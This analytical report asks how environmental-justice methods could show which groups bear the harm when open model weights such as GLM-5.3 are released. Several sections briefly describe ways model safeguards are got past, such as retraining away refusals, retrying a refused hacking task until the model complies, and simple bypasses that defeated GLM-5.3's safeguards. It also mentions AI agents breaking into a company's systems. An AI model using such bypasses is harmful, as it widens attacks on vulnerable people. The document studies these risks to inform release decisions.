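# Assessing who bears the harm when model weights are released

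## The release decision and the two environmental methods

A trained AI model's weights are the numbers, more than a trillion of them in the largest models, that determine what it produces from a given input. Some developers keep the weights private and offer only hosted access, which means people use the model through the developer's servers. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change. Publication has benefits, but it also helps people who want to break into computer systems or defraud or harass others. The harm they do may fall mostly on a few groups, which may not be the groups that benefit.

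Pollution raises a similar problem. A landfill takes the waste of a whole region, and its neighbours live with the smell and the contaminated water. US environmental regulators have used two methods to deal with this. Cumulative-impact assessment examines all the burdens a group already bears before more are added. Disparate-impact analysis examines whether a decision that treats everyone alike on paper harms one group much more than others. It is an open question whether either method could help a developer or a government decide about releasing model weights, and very little has been written about it.

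### Why a release is final

Under hosted access, every request passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can see and act on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automatically screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close a user's account, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A downloaded copy has no such filter, and nobody can revoke access to it.

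Some safeguards are built into the weights and remain after release. The main one is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It is fragile because it works by adjusting the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. An attacker can train the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers refusal training often easy to reverse in this way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that the institute's testers got past refusals without any retraining. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they repeated the attempt a few times until it complied.

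If a developer takes the weights down, everyone who has already downloaded them can still share them and run them on private machines, where outsiders can't monitor their use. AISI therefore describes the risk of misuse from a dangerous open-weight model as persistent and irreversible. Researchers are working on partial remedies, such as keeping harmful material out of the training data or making the weights resist tampering, but Newsroom America mentions a recent preprint in which no current approach withstood every tampering attack. Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts under hosted access and becomes more open as evidence of its safety builds up. A developer can monitor and correct a hosted model after launch, but it has to finish its assessment before publishing the weights because it can't recall them.

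### Open-weight models in late 2026

The most capable models are closed, meaning that the developer offers hosted access only, but open-weight models are close behind. AISI measured the lag in cyber capabilities, the skills needed to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. On 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On longer exercises, in which a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

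The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers the comparison on them weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Two other evaluators arrived at similar figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), judged the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 to be similar to those of the same closed model, which is four months older. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3, the successor from August, lags by 6 to 7 months on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. All of these estimates concern hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other capabilities.

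Price also affects who can use a capability. One long attack exercise cost AISI's testers about $85 with the closed models they used for comparison. They estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. *Red Lines* (2026), a US report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable systems with open weights. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (June 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert ranks Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes GLM, highest among them by reputation. American companies also publish weights, including Google with its Gemma models and OpenAI with the gpt-oss models of 2025.

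The case for releasing weights is substantial. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and can adapt it to a particular task. It can also rely on the model, since no provider can alter or withdraw it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires the weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for openness (MIT Technology Review, cited in *Media Monitor*, 2026).

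### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 brought these arguments into public debate in the autumn of 2026. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August, giving only selected security partners access in the meantime. It had trained the model on practice hacking tasks in controlled environments and judged it so capable that it wanted two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to the company's documentation, the model's hacking skills had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop working attacks on real vulnerabilities, the score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4. Cornelißen gives a hardware minimum of 217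 gigabytes, which rules out ordinary laptops but would hardly stop an organised group.

Anthropic set out the case against the release on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The paper concludes that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but acknowledges that defenders can use the same capabilities. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept to a restricted group. Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in the case against the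 release. Anyone with the weights and some skill can remove the safeguards by retraining, so the bypass rates mainly show how little effort an attacker without that skill needs.

Z.ai had argued from the start that defenders need the model. In an August post on X quoted by Axios, the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the published model.

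Supporters of openness point to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The safeguards on closed US models blocked Hugging Face's questions about the attack, so it investigated with GLM-5.2 instead. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* calls this a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. Lambert added in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. According to Blanco, he thinks this weakens the call for a ban. The lack of attributions is thin evidence in either direction, because a month is short and an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai, so investigators may never learn which model was involved.

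Most of this argument compares attackers as a whole with defenders as a whole, but defenders differ. A software project with active maintainers can scan its code and repair it within days, while a small clinic that runs old software gains nothing until somebody installs the repair. If the release helps the project and exposes the clinic, the clinic is worse off even when the total effect is favourable.

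### What release tests ask

Before a release, developers and governments mostly assess a model's capabilities and the severity and likelihood of harm. AISI and CAISI report their results as comparisons with earlier models. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that earlier tools did not make possible and that would be sudden or impossible to remedy. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy remained weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the framework's high-risk threshold, and it added little to what other open-weight models already offered. The comparison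 with other open-weight models is a form of marginal-risk analysis, which counts only the risk that a release adds.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the capabilities that would enable them. One outcome is the automated takeover of a corporate network that follows best security practice, so a model that can break into only poorly protected organisations does not reach this threshold. Another is fraud against individuals or companies, but only if the damage is widespread.

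The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the most capable models, including open-weight ones. Developers that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and define in advance the tiers of risk they will accept. They may consider particular groups when doing so, but the code does not require them to set a risk tier for any group.

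None of the three documents makes a release depend on who bears the harm. Elsewhere in EU law, the AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected when they put a high-risk AI system to use. They can do so because they know where and for what purpose they will use the system, which a developer that publishes weights usually doesn't know.

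### Environmental justice

Environmental justice is a movement, and now also a field of research and regulation, concerned with who lives with pollution. It took shape in the United States through disputes over waste. In 1982 residents of Warren County, a poor and mostly Black part of North Carolina, tried to stop trucks from bringing soil contaminated with toxic chemicals to a new landfill. Police arrested more than 500 people, and the landfill opened. A year later the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, examined the four large off-site hazardous-waste landfills in eight southeastern states and found that Black residents were the majority in three of the four surrounding communities.

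Four sites are a small sample. *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, published by the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice in 1987, compared postal-code areas across the country and made the subject a national one. Minority residents made up an average of 24% of the population in areas with one commercial hazardous-waste facility and 12% in areas with none. Race predicted the location of facilities better than income or house prices did. This kind of comparison shows a pattern at one moment, but it cannot show whether companies chose minority neighbourhoods or the neighbourhoods changed after the facilities arrived.

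Federal policy followed in February 1994, when President Clinton issued Executive Order 12898. Under the order, agencies had to look for any "disproportionately high and adverse" effects that their work had on the health or surroundings of poor and minority communities, and to deal with what they found. The order gave nobody a right to sue. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state laws stayed in place, including one in New Jersey that ties certain permits to the burdens a community already faces.

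### Cumulative impact and disparate impact

The phrase "disproportionately high" combines two distinct ideas, because an effect can be high without being disproportionate, or vice versa.

Cumulative impact concerns how high the burden is. California's environmental agency adopted a working definition in 2005. It covers the combined exposures and effects on health or the environment from all pollution in an area, whatever the source, whether the release is routine or accidental, and whether it reaches people through air, water or soil. It also takes account of sensitive populations and of social and economic conditions, as far as data allow. The definition responds to a weakness of ordinary permits, which check each facility against its own limits, so ten facilities can all comply and together still overload a neighbourhood. In these assessments, a stressor is any source of harm or strain,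 and a group's vulnerability is how much a given exposure harms it and how hard it is for the group to recover.

Disparate impact is a disproportionate adverse effect on a group from a rule or act that is neutral on its face, whatever the intent behind it. The idea comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a school diploma and test scores for better jobs. The requirement applied to everyone but excluded Black applicants far more often, and the court held it unlawful because the company could not show that it was related to job performance. Federal agencies later wrote the same principle into rules for bodies that receive federal money, including state environmental agencies, though the government has been withdrawing such rules since 2025.

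The two methods can give different answers about a new incinerator. If it adds the same small amount of soot to every district of a city, there is no disparate impact, but the cumulative impact may be unacceptable in a district that already has a refinery, a motorway and high rates of asthma. If all the soot lands on one otherwise clean and healthy district, the disparate impact is obvious, but the cumulative impact there may still be modest.

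The distinction applies to weights by analogy. For the small clinic with old software, a cumulative-impact assessment would examine what the release adds to the ransomware, fraud and staff shortages the clinic already copes with. A disparate-impact analysis would compare the clinic's added harm with that of better-protected organisations. The decision to publish is neutral on its face, since everyone can download the same file.

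### The nearest precedent

No developer or regulator is known to have used either method when deciding whether weights should be released. The closest proposal concerns audits of algorithms in general. Rakova and Dobbe (2023) argue in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* that people who assess algorithms can learn from the longer experience of environmental justice. In their account, an algorithm is part of a larger system of people, natural surroundings and technology, and its effects arise from the links between these parts, so an audit that examines only the data and the code will miss those effects.

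The paper draws three recommendations from this. First, an audit should take in a wider range of inputs and make its results more open. Second, people who suffer harm should have meaningful access to redress. Third, the evaluation should be tied to places and relationships, so that it captures what a system does in a particular community. The paper turns these into qualitative questions for the parties to an audit, including policymakers, practitioners and grassroots groups.

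Part of the paper deals with carbon emissions and water pollution from computing, which are a separate issue from the harm that people do with released weights. The paper's broader approach is still relevant to weights because it involves looking at the people affected and the conditions they already live in.

Rakova and Dobbe offer their questions as a starting point for dialogue and investigation, but they give no threshold or rule for turning the answers into a decision to publish or withhold. They cite a survey of 189 people involved in algorithm audits, who named a lack of buy-in and a lack of enforcement powers as their biggest challenges. The recommendation on place is also hard to follow for a file that anyone can copy, because the developer has to decide without knowing which communities it will affect.

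## Setting the comparison and choosing the groups

To judge a release, an assessor compares what would happen if the developer published the weights with what would happen if it did not. The harm each group would suffer without the release is the baseline for measuring marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides this comparison into six steps adapted from computer security. The paper covers the risk to society as a whole. This report extends each step to individual groups, by analogy with environmental practice.

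### The six steps by group

To define the threat, the assessor first identifies the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and the likely attackers and their resources. A group assessment also needs the likely victims, who depend partly on the attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Z.ai with the safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to get past refusals to actors with resources like a developer's own. A professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. An ordinary user with that copy might target a former partner, while an organised gang is more likely to work through lists of strangers.

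The second step is to describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. For sexual images made without consent, Kapoor and colleagues point to the long use of Photoshop and to a bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. To describe this risk by group, the assessor would need a rate for every group, in the same units and over the same period. Under-reporting is a serious problem, because victims who distrust the police or cannot communicate with them may never appear in the figures.

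Existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, come third. In the group version, assessors have to establish whom these defences protect. A filter built mainly on English messages may miss fraud in Tagalog, and a bank's warning does not help a customer who cannot read it.

After describing the threat, the existing risk and the defences, the assessor looks for evidence of marginal risk. The comparison can be with the world as it is or with a hypothetical alternative such as hosted access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted access is safe, since its safeguards also fail. The assessor should not apply one overall percentage to every group, because a fluent model adds little for a fraudster who already writes good English but may let him target a community whose language nobody in his gang speaks.

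The fifth step is to estimate how easily people can defend themselves against the new risk. A group assessment needs to cover when each group will have a defence as well as how it will work, because some groups get one years after others. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, as GLM-5.3 showed, and small clinics are among the defenders least likely to invest in those tools.

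Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions. Each group needs its own range, which will usually be wider for small groups.

Few assessments complete these steps even for the public as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with what is already available. Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk and leaves out risks nobody has thought of yet.

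### When small additions pile up

The size of a marginal risk depends heavily on what the assessor treats as already available. OpenAI's gpt-oss models added little to what other open-weight models already offered. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's best closed model. The release would have added much more if no open-weight models of that standard had existed.

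A developer can also argue that a competitor would soon have published a similar model. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, so a developer whose open weights match today's closed models could claim that its release adds only the harm done in the months before the competitor's release.

Such arguments can be correct for each release and still lead to a bad result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on AI risks, warns that small increases can compound over successive releases into a large increase in total risk, even if each looks acceptable on its own. Suppose that ten releases each raise harm by 5% over the level they find. Harm then stands at 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63 times its original level, a rise of 63%. A developer that resets the baseline before each release will only ever see 5%. (If each release instead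 added 5% of the original level, the total rise would be 50%.)

The same percentage increase also adds more harm in a group that started with more. If serious losses rose by 63%, a group that began with 100 a year per 100,000 people would end with 163, and one that began with 400 would end with 652, so the second group would bear four times as much additional harm.

The marginal risks of separate releases may add up to less than the harm the releases do together. If two developers publish equally capable models in the same week, attackers would have had one model even without the other. Each release then has a marginal risk of zero, although the two together may do great damage.

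Tse and colleagues acknowledge the problem of accumulation and recommend that developers periodically review whether the trend in capabilities requires a different release threshold. But they also base the level of scrutiny on how far a model is behind the best closed models, and models well behind get lighter checks. As closed models improve, a capability that once required a full evaluation will get a light one, however much harm people have suffered from it in the meantime.

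Cumulative-impact assessment avoids the problem because it also counts the existing burden. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) describes how California does this for pollution, using a mapping tool run by its Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA). In the model example, someone assessing the tenth release would have to take into account that the group's harm has already risen from 100 to 155, and consider whether the group can bear any more.

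The drawback of this is that a developer whose model adds very little harm could be refused permission to release it because earlier models added a lot. A pollution regulator can share out the effort by making older plants cut their emissions. Nobody can do that with weights that are already public, so the whole restriction falls on new releases. Developers would also have a reason to publish early, before the limit was reached. And a refusal may achieve little if attackers can keep using an older model that is nearly as good.

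An assessor therefore needs both figures and should keep them separate. The existing burden helps to show how much more a group can bear, and the marginal risk shows how much risk this release adds. August and colleagues warn against using CalEnviroScreen to assess the effects of a proposed action, since it describes conditions at one point in time.

### Ways of dividing the population

CalEnviroScreen ranks California's census tracts, about 9,100 small areas with roughly equal populations, by a score that combines pollution with vulnerability. Grouping people by place is the natural choice for pollution, but the harm from released weights can vary by several other characteristics.

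| Grouping | Harm it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Place | An attack on a hospital or water company that serves one area | Harm that arrives by phone or internet |
| Demographic trait | Sexual images made without consent, which fall heavily on women | Differences in wealth or health among people who share the trait |
| Occupation | Harassment of journalists, or attacks on volunteers who maintain software | People without paid work, and families |
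| Language | Fraud in a language that filters and banks handle badly | Fluent speakers who are vulnerable for other reasons |
| Role | Any harm that spreads beyond the intended victim | Differences among people in the same role |

The roles are target (the person an attacker aims at), user (someone who runs the model or a product built on it) and bystander (someone who is neither but is still harmed). Users can be harmed without any attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that the original developer cannot make them install a correction. In a fraud, the bystander might be a daughter who repays her father's debts, or a charity whose genuine calls people no longer trust.

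An assessor should start with how the misuse causes harm, and separate out a group only if there is reason to expect that the misuse will reach its members more often or hurt them more. Testing every available trait produces false alarms. If an assessor tests 40 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level, about two will show an apparent excess by chance even if the release affects everyone alike. For the same reason, the assessor should fix the list of groups before seeing any results and explain any group added later.

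### Small, overlapping and scattered groups

Some groups are too small for the data to show a change. A community of 2,000 people with an annual rate of 400 serious fraud losses per 100,000 people would expect eight cases a year, but chance alone will move the number between about three and thirteen in most years. If a release raised the rate by half, the community would have around twelve cases, which nobody could distinguish from a bad year. In a group of 5 million with the same initial rate, that increase would mean 10,000 more cases.

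Environmental agencies have the same trouble with local health data. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* explains that privacy rules and small numbers of cases make reliable local cancer figures hard to find. The agency could have used federal estimates, which apply statistical models to survey answers to produce figures for small areas, but it and its community partners agreed that these did not fully reflect the cancer risks of disadvantaged communities. They did accept estimates from the same source for diabetes. Such estimates work best where a place resembles others with similar residents, so they are likely to miss a harm specific to one place. Someone assessing a weight release could also pool several years of data or merge similar groups, but pooling takes time, and merging can hide the worst-off group. Where none of this works, testimony from the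 people concerned may be the only evidence, and missing data should not be treated as a sign of no harm.

The data may also leave people out. OEHHA acknowledges that the census survey behind several of its indicators may undercount undocumented and homeless residents. Fraud statistics probably have similar gaps, since people who fear deportation have a reason not to report a loss.

People also belong to several groups at once. An older woman with little command of the main language may be at greater risk than either trait alone would suggest. If the assessor counts her in both groups, the group totals add up to more than the population. If the assessor counts her only once, one group loses a member who may be among its worst affected. Separate groups suit calculations of total harm, while overlapping groups are better for finding who suffers most. Combining every trait is rarely practical,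 because ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, most with very few people. It makes more sense to combine only traits that are likely to reinforce each other.

When harm has no location, the assessor has to follow people through other records, such as bank refunds, helpline calls and victim surveys. The groups may also be in other countries. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability can pose an acceptable or unacceptable risk depending on how resilient the society receiving it is. A developer cannot publish weights only for resilient societies, so a list of groups from its home country alone will be incomplete.

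### Race or its proxies

Several of the 23 indicators that August and colleagues describe concern social conditions, including poverty, unemployment and linguistic isolation, which measures limited English in households. California left race out of the indicators so that more state agencies could use the tool, since the law restricts the use of race in several kinds of public decision. New Jersey made the minority share of residents one of its tests for an overburdened community.

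Leaving race out of the tool has a scientific justification as well as a legal one. Asthma and poverty can make soot more dangerous to people, whereas skin colour does not, and the tool measures asthma and poverty directly. Critics reply that these measures do not capture everything that race does. In data from 2004 to 2013, Californian tracts with more Latino residents tended to have more pollution even after adjusting for economic disadvantage. A proxy based on income will also miss a middle-income Black neighbourhood that is beside a refinery because of past discrimination.

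Proxies can also change while the pollution stays. In one tract of Bayview-Hunters Point, a part of San Francisco with a contaminated former naval shipyard, the population doubled between the last two versions of the tool and the score fell sharply. OEHHA thinks wealthier people probably moved into new housing and improved the tract's social indicators. It accepts that long-term residents may have seen no improvement in their daily environment. An indicator for race might not have prevented this, because newcomers can also change a tract's racial make-up. The problem arises because the tool describes places rather than the particular people in them who bear the burden.

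The dispute is easier to handle if scoring and reporting are separate. An agency can leave race out of a score that allocates money and still publish the results by race, so that people can see whether the score overlooks anyone. A developer assessing a release could do the same. However, few developers would have the data, and racial categories differ between countries.

The right choice of groups also depends on the harm. When fraud exploits poor command of a language, language is part of the cause, so grouping people by language is more accurate than grouping them by ethnicity. In racist harassment, the attackers select their victims by race, so measures of income or language can't replace race.

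### Who chooses the groups

An assessor working alone will tend to choose groups and harms that already appear in the data. OEHHA's *Mapping Local Knowledge and Experiences* (2026) argues for involving the people affected because official data often lack residents' own experience of pollution, so agencies make decisions with incomplete information. OEHHA gave eight community organisations 12-month contracts from June 2024 to help design version 5.0 of CalEnviroScreen before the public saw a draft. It selected them from groups it already knew, based on their environmental work and their involvement in earlier versions.

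The organisations changed what the tool measures. They thought the 1-kilometre zone around hazardous-waste facilities left out people who felt the effects. The agency tested six other distances, the organisations compared the results with what they knew of their areas, and the zone for the largest facilities grew to 4 kilometres. The update also added an indicator for diabetes.

All eight organisations wanted to include oil and gas wells. About 3.5 million Californians live in tracts within a kilometre of one, but the wells are concentrated in a few parts of the state, and an indicator has to represent a statewide concern. The agency therefore merged the wells with small sources of air pollution such as petrol stations. Requiring a concern to be statewide makes it harder to detect the concentrated harm that a group assessment is meant to find. Meta's condition that fraud must be widespread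 has the same effect.

The draft appeared in January 2026 and drew more than 100 comments. One outside letter, *Public Comment on CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026), praised the agency for valuing lived experience. Residents of Bayview-Hunters Point complained that the scores were implausible, which led the agency to discover that it had left out some of the area's diesel emissions and a hazardous waste producer listed at the wrong address. The agency's own checks had not caught the problem.

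Consultation did not settle how much each indicator should count, and OEHHA called changes to the weighting "not feasible" for this version. People also still disagreed about who deserves priority. Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin were in the top 25% in the draft but not in the final version released in July, according to the news organisation CalMatters (2026). OEHHA attributed the changes to newer data and corrections. The ranking matters because the state reserves a quarter of the money from its carbon market for disadvantaged communities, which have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015. Brightline Defense's *Bay Area Unites to Fix CalEnviroScreen!* reports that more than 100 organisations joined a campaign against the tool's results and that over 2,500 residents signed a letter to the governor. Better consultation might have reduced the anger, but it could not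 have satisfied everyone, because one tract can enter the top quarter only if another leaves it.

Commenters also disagreed about who should take part. Some wanted more rural and Tribal communities, and others objected that local government and industry were absent from the design stage. The agency had described the eight organisations as equal partners, but in its reply to the comments it called itself the "lead and ultimate decision-maker".

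A developer would have less time for consultation. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, whereas the Californian contracts ran for a year. A developer may also not want to discuss an unreleased model's dangers with outsiders. Both problems would be smaller if consultation took place before there was a particular model to assess. A standing panel that included migrant associations, charities for older people and fraud helplines could choose the groups and harms once and revise them periodically. Each release would then be assessed on terms the developer had not set.

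### An invented example

The following example and its figures are invented. A developer has a model that speaks and writes convincingly. The harm is serious loss to impersonation fraud, in which a criminal poses as a bank, an official or a relative. The country has 100 million adults in three groups. Group C consists of adults of any age with limited command of the main language. The remaining adults are in group A if they are under 60 and in group B if they are 60 or over.

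The baseline is the yearly rate of serious losses if the developer does not release the model in any form. The three options add to this rate as follows.

| Serious losses per 100,000 people a year | Group A: under 60 | Group B: 60 and over | Group C: limited command of the main language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of adults | 70 million | 25 million | 5 million |
| Baseline | 100 | 300 | 400 |
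| Option 1: publish the full weights | +10 | +40 | +200 |
| Option 2: publish a version stronger in the main language and weaker in others | +16 | +52 | +56 |
| Option 3: offer hosted access only | +5 | +15 | +20 |

Under option 1, group C's rate would rise from 400 to 600. The full model is fluent in languages that few fraudsters speak, and the filters and bank warnings that protect other people work badly in those languages. Option 2 removes much of that fluency but makes the model more convincing in the main language, so groups A and B suffer more harm than under option 1. Under option 3, the developer keeps control of access, which reduces the additional harm to every group without eliminating it.

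The figures cover only harm. Tse and colleagues count adaptation to less widely spoken languages among the benefits of open weights. Under option 2, group C would face less fraud but would also lose some of that benefit.

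## Measuring who is exposed

In the invented example, publishing the full weights adds 200 serious losses per 100,000 people in group C. A real assessor would have to estimate that figure from evidence about who comes into contact with the hazard, how often and how strongly. Environmental scientists call such contact "exposure", and they have found that their results can depend heavily on how they measure it.

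### The exposure chain

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) traces pollution along a chain. In the EPA's illustration, a factory is the source, and the release is whatever leaves its smokestack. Wind carries the substance away, and sunlight may change it on the way. Contact occurs when somebody breathes it in, the dose is the amount that enters the body, and harm may follow.

EPA sets out its methods in *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019). According to a summary in the trade magazine ISHN, exposure occurs only if a person and a substance meet in both space and time. An older EPA page, *Human Health*, likewise requires a complete pathway between the two, so a contaminated well exposes no one if nobody drinks from it. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) points out that without exposure there is no dose. The strength of a source therefore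 does not by itself show how much harm it does.

By analogy, a similar chain connects published weights with the people they harm.

| Pollution | Released weights | Data on released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What the model is capable of | Good: outsiders can test any published model |
| Release | Copies and modified versions | Partial: public download counts, but nothing on private copies |
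| Transport | Misusers who obtain and run a copy | Almost none |
| Contact | Calls, messages, images and break-ins that reach a target | Scattered among banks, phone companies and platforms |
| Dose | Attempts that get past filters and people's own caution | Very little |
| Harm | Lost money, distress, interrupted services | Complaints and surveys, with large gaps |

Evaluators can measure a model's capabilities before release, and police and charities record harm afterwards. Hardly anyone observes the steps in between, so it is rarely possible to connect a particular loss to a particular model.

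The analogy to pollution is limited because pollution thins out as it spreads, while every copy of a model works as well as the first. Pollution carried by wind also reaches whoever is downwind, whereas a fraudster may look for people who are easy to deceive, so the most vulnerable group may also become the most exposed.

Exposure and vulnerability are still worth measuring separately. Suppose a group of 100,000 people receives 100,000 fraudulent calls a year and one call in 1,000 succeeds, causing 100 losses. Another group of the same size receives only 20,000 calls, but one in 50 succeeds, causing 400 losses. The second group has a fifth of the exposure but four times the harm. A model that doubled the calls to everyone would double the losses in both groups. A model that made calls more convincing only in the second group's language would increase only that group's losses.

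### Who counts as a neighbour

Early studies of waste sites measured exposure crudely, by comparing postal-code areas or census tracts that contained a site with those that did not. This method, known as unit-hazard coincidence, treats everyone in an area with a site as exposed and everyone else as unexposed.

In *Reassessing racial and socioeconomic disparities in environmental justice research* (2006), Paul Mohai and Robin Saha explained why it is inaccurate to classify people as exposed based on whether their census tract contains a hazardous-waste facility. Tracts with facilities ranged from less than 0.1 square miles to more than 7,500, so some residents counted as exposed lived far from the site. Many people close to a site were counted as unexposed, because 49% of the facilities were within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary.

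The alternative is to draw a circle around each facility and count the people inside it. Researchers then need a rule for tracts that are only partly inside the circle. They can include a tract if at least half of its area is inside, or they can count its residents in proportion to area, so that a tract with a quarter of its land inside contributes a quarter of its residents.

*Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste* (Mohai and Saha, 2007) applied both approaches to the same 608 commercial facilities and 1990 census data. The distance figures below use the half-area rule.

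| Area | People of colour | People below the poverty line |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tracts containing a facility | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| All other tracts | 24.2% | 13.1% |
| Within 1 mile of a facility | 46.2% | 20.6% |
| More than 1 mile away | 24.0% | 13.0% |

The racial gap grew from 1.2 percentage points to 22.2, although the facilities and residents were the same. Dividing tracts in proportion to area gave 43.2% within a mile, so the choice of rule for partial tracts made little difference.

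The choice of measure also affected whether race appeared to matter. When the researchers compared tracts with and without a facility, and controlled for income, occupation and similar factors, the shares of Black and Hispanic residents did not help predict where the facilities were. With the distance-based measures, both shares did. This suggests that race had a separate role, perhaps through discrimination in housing or in choosing sites, but data from one year cannot show which.

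*Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) followed 319 facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. Companies had tended to put them in neighbourhoods where people of colour were already over-represented. The population kept changing afterwards, but mostly in the same direction as before. This largely answers the question that the 1987 national study had left open. For facilities that opened in the late 1960s, a comparison of tracts would have reversed the result, because the tracts containing a facility had a slightly larger white share than those without one.

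A circle around a site is still a rough measure of exposure. *Disproportionate Proximity to Environmental Health Hazards* (Chakraborty, Maantay and Brender, 2011) reviewed 80 studies and found that researchers often chose the radius arbitrarily and used the same one for every facility, whatever it emitted. Circles also don't account for wind. Plume models can, and one EPA model follows chemicals for up to 44 miles from a plant, but they need a lot of data and cover only some kinds of pollution. Mohai and Saha accept that living near a site is not the same as being exposed to a health risk, but they defend using distance because it gives definite numbers where plume data are incomplete, and because neighbours also put up with noise, smells and lower property values.

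### Users and targets

Counting a model's users does not show who is exposed to deliberate misuse, because the targets may not be users themselves. User data is the easiest to get, since a platform can see how many people download a model and perhaps where they are. These figures are useful for measuring harms that people suffer through their own use of a model, such as bad medical advice. But a man may download an image model to make sexual pictures of a woman in another country who has never used AI, and a profile of downloaders would not include her.

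MIT's 2026 survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 specialists. It used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others'. The panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and thought that governments and developers of general-purpose models had the main responsibility for dealing with them. Of 14 economic sectors, it rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

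These are opinions about future risks, not counts of victims. The survey defined exposure as how far people and organisations "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". By that definition, a pensioner who has never used AI has almost no exposure, even if scammers often call her using a cloned voice. The survey's measure of vulnerability also included sensitivity, meaning the harm a group would suffer if the hazard occurred, which may correct some of this error. But sectors that use little AI, such as agriculture and hotels, still received low ratings. Those ratings are reasonable for faults in an organisation's own AI systems, but they are a poor guide to the risk of attacks from outside.

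The experts did not rate groups by age, sex or language. One survey category combines fraud with humiliating or sexual imagery, so a single rating covers harms with very different victims.

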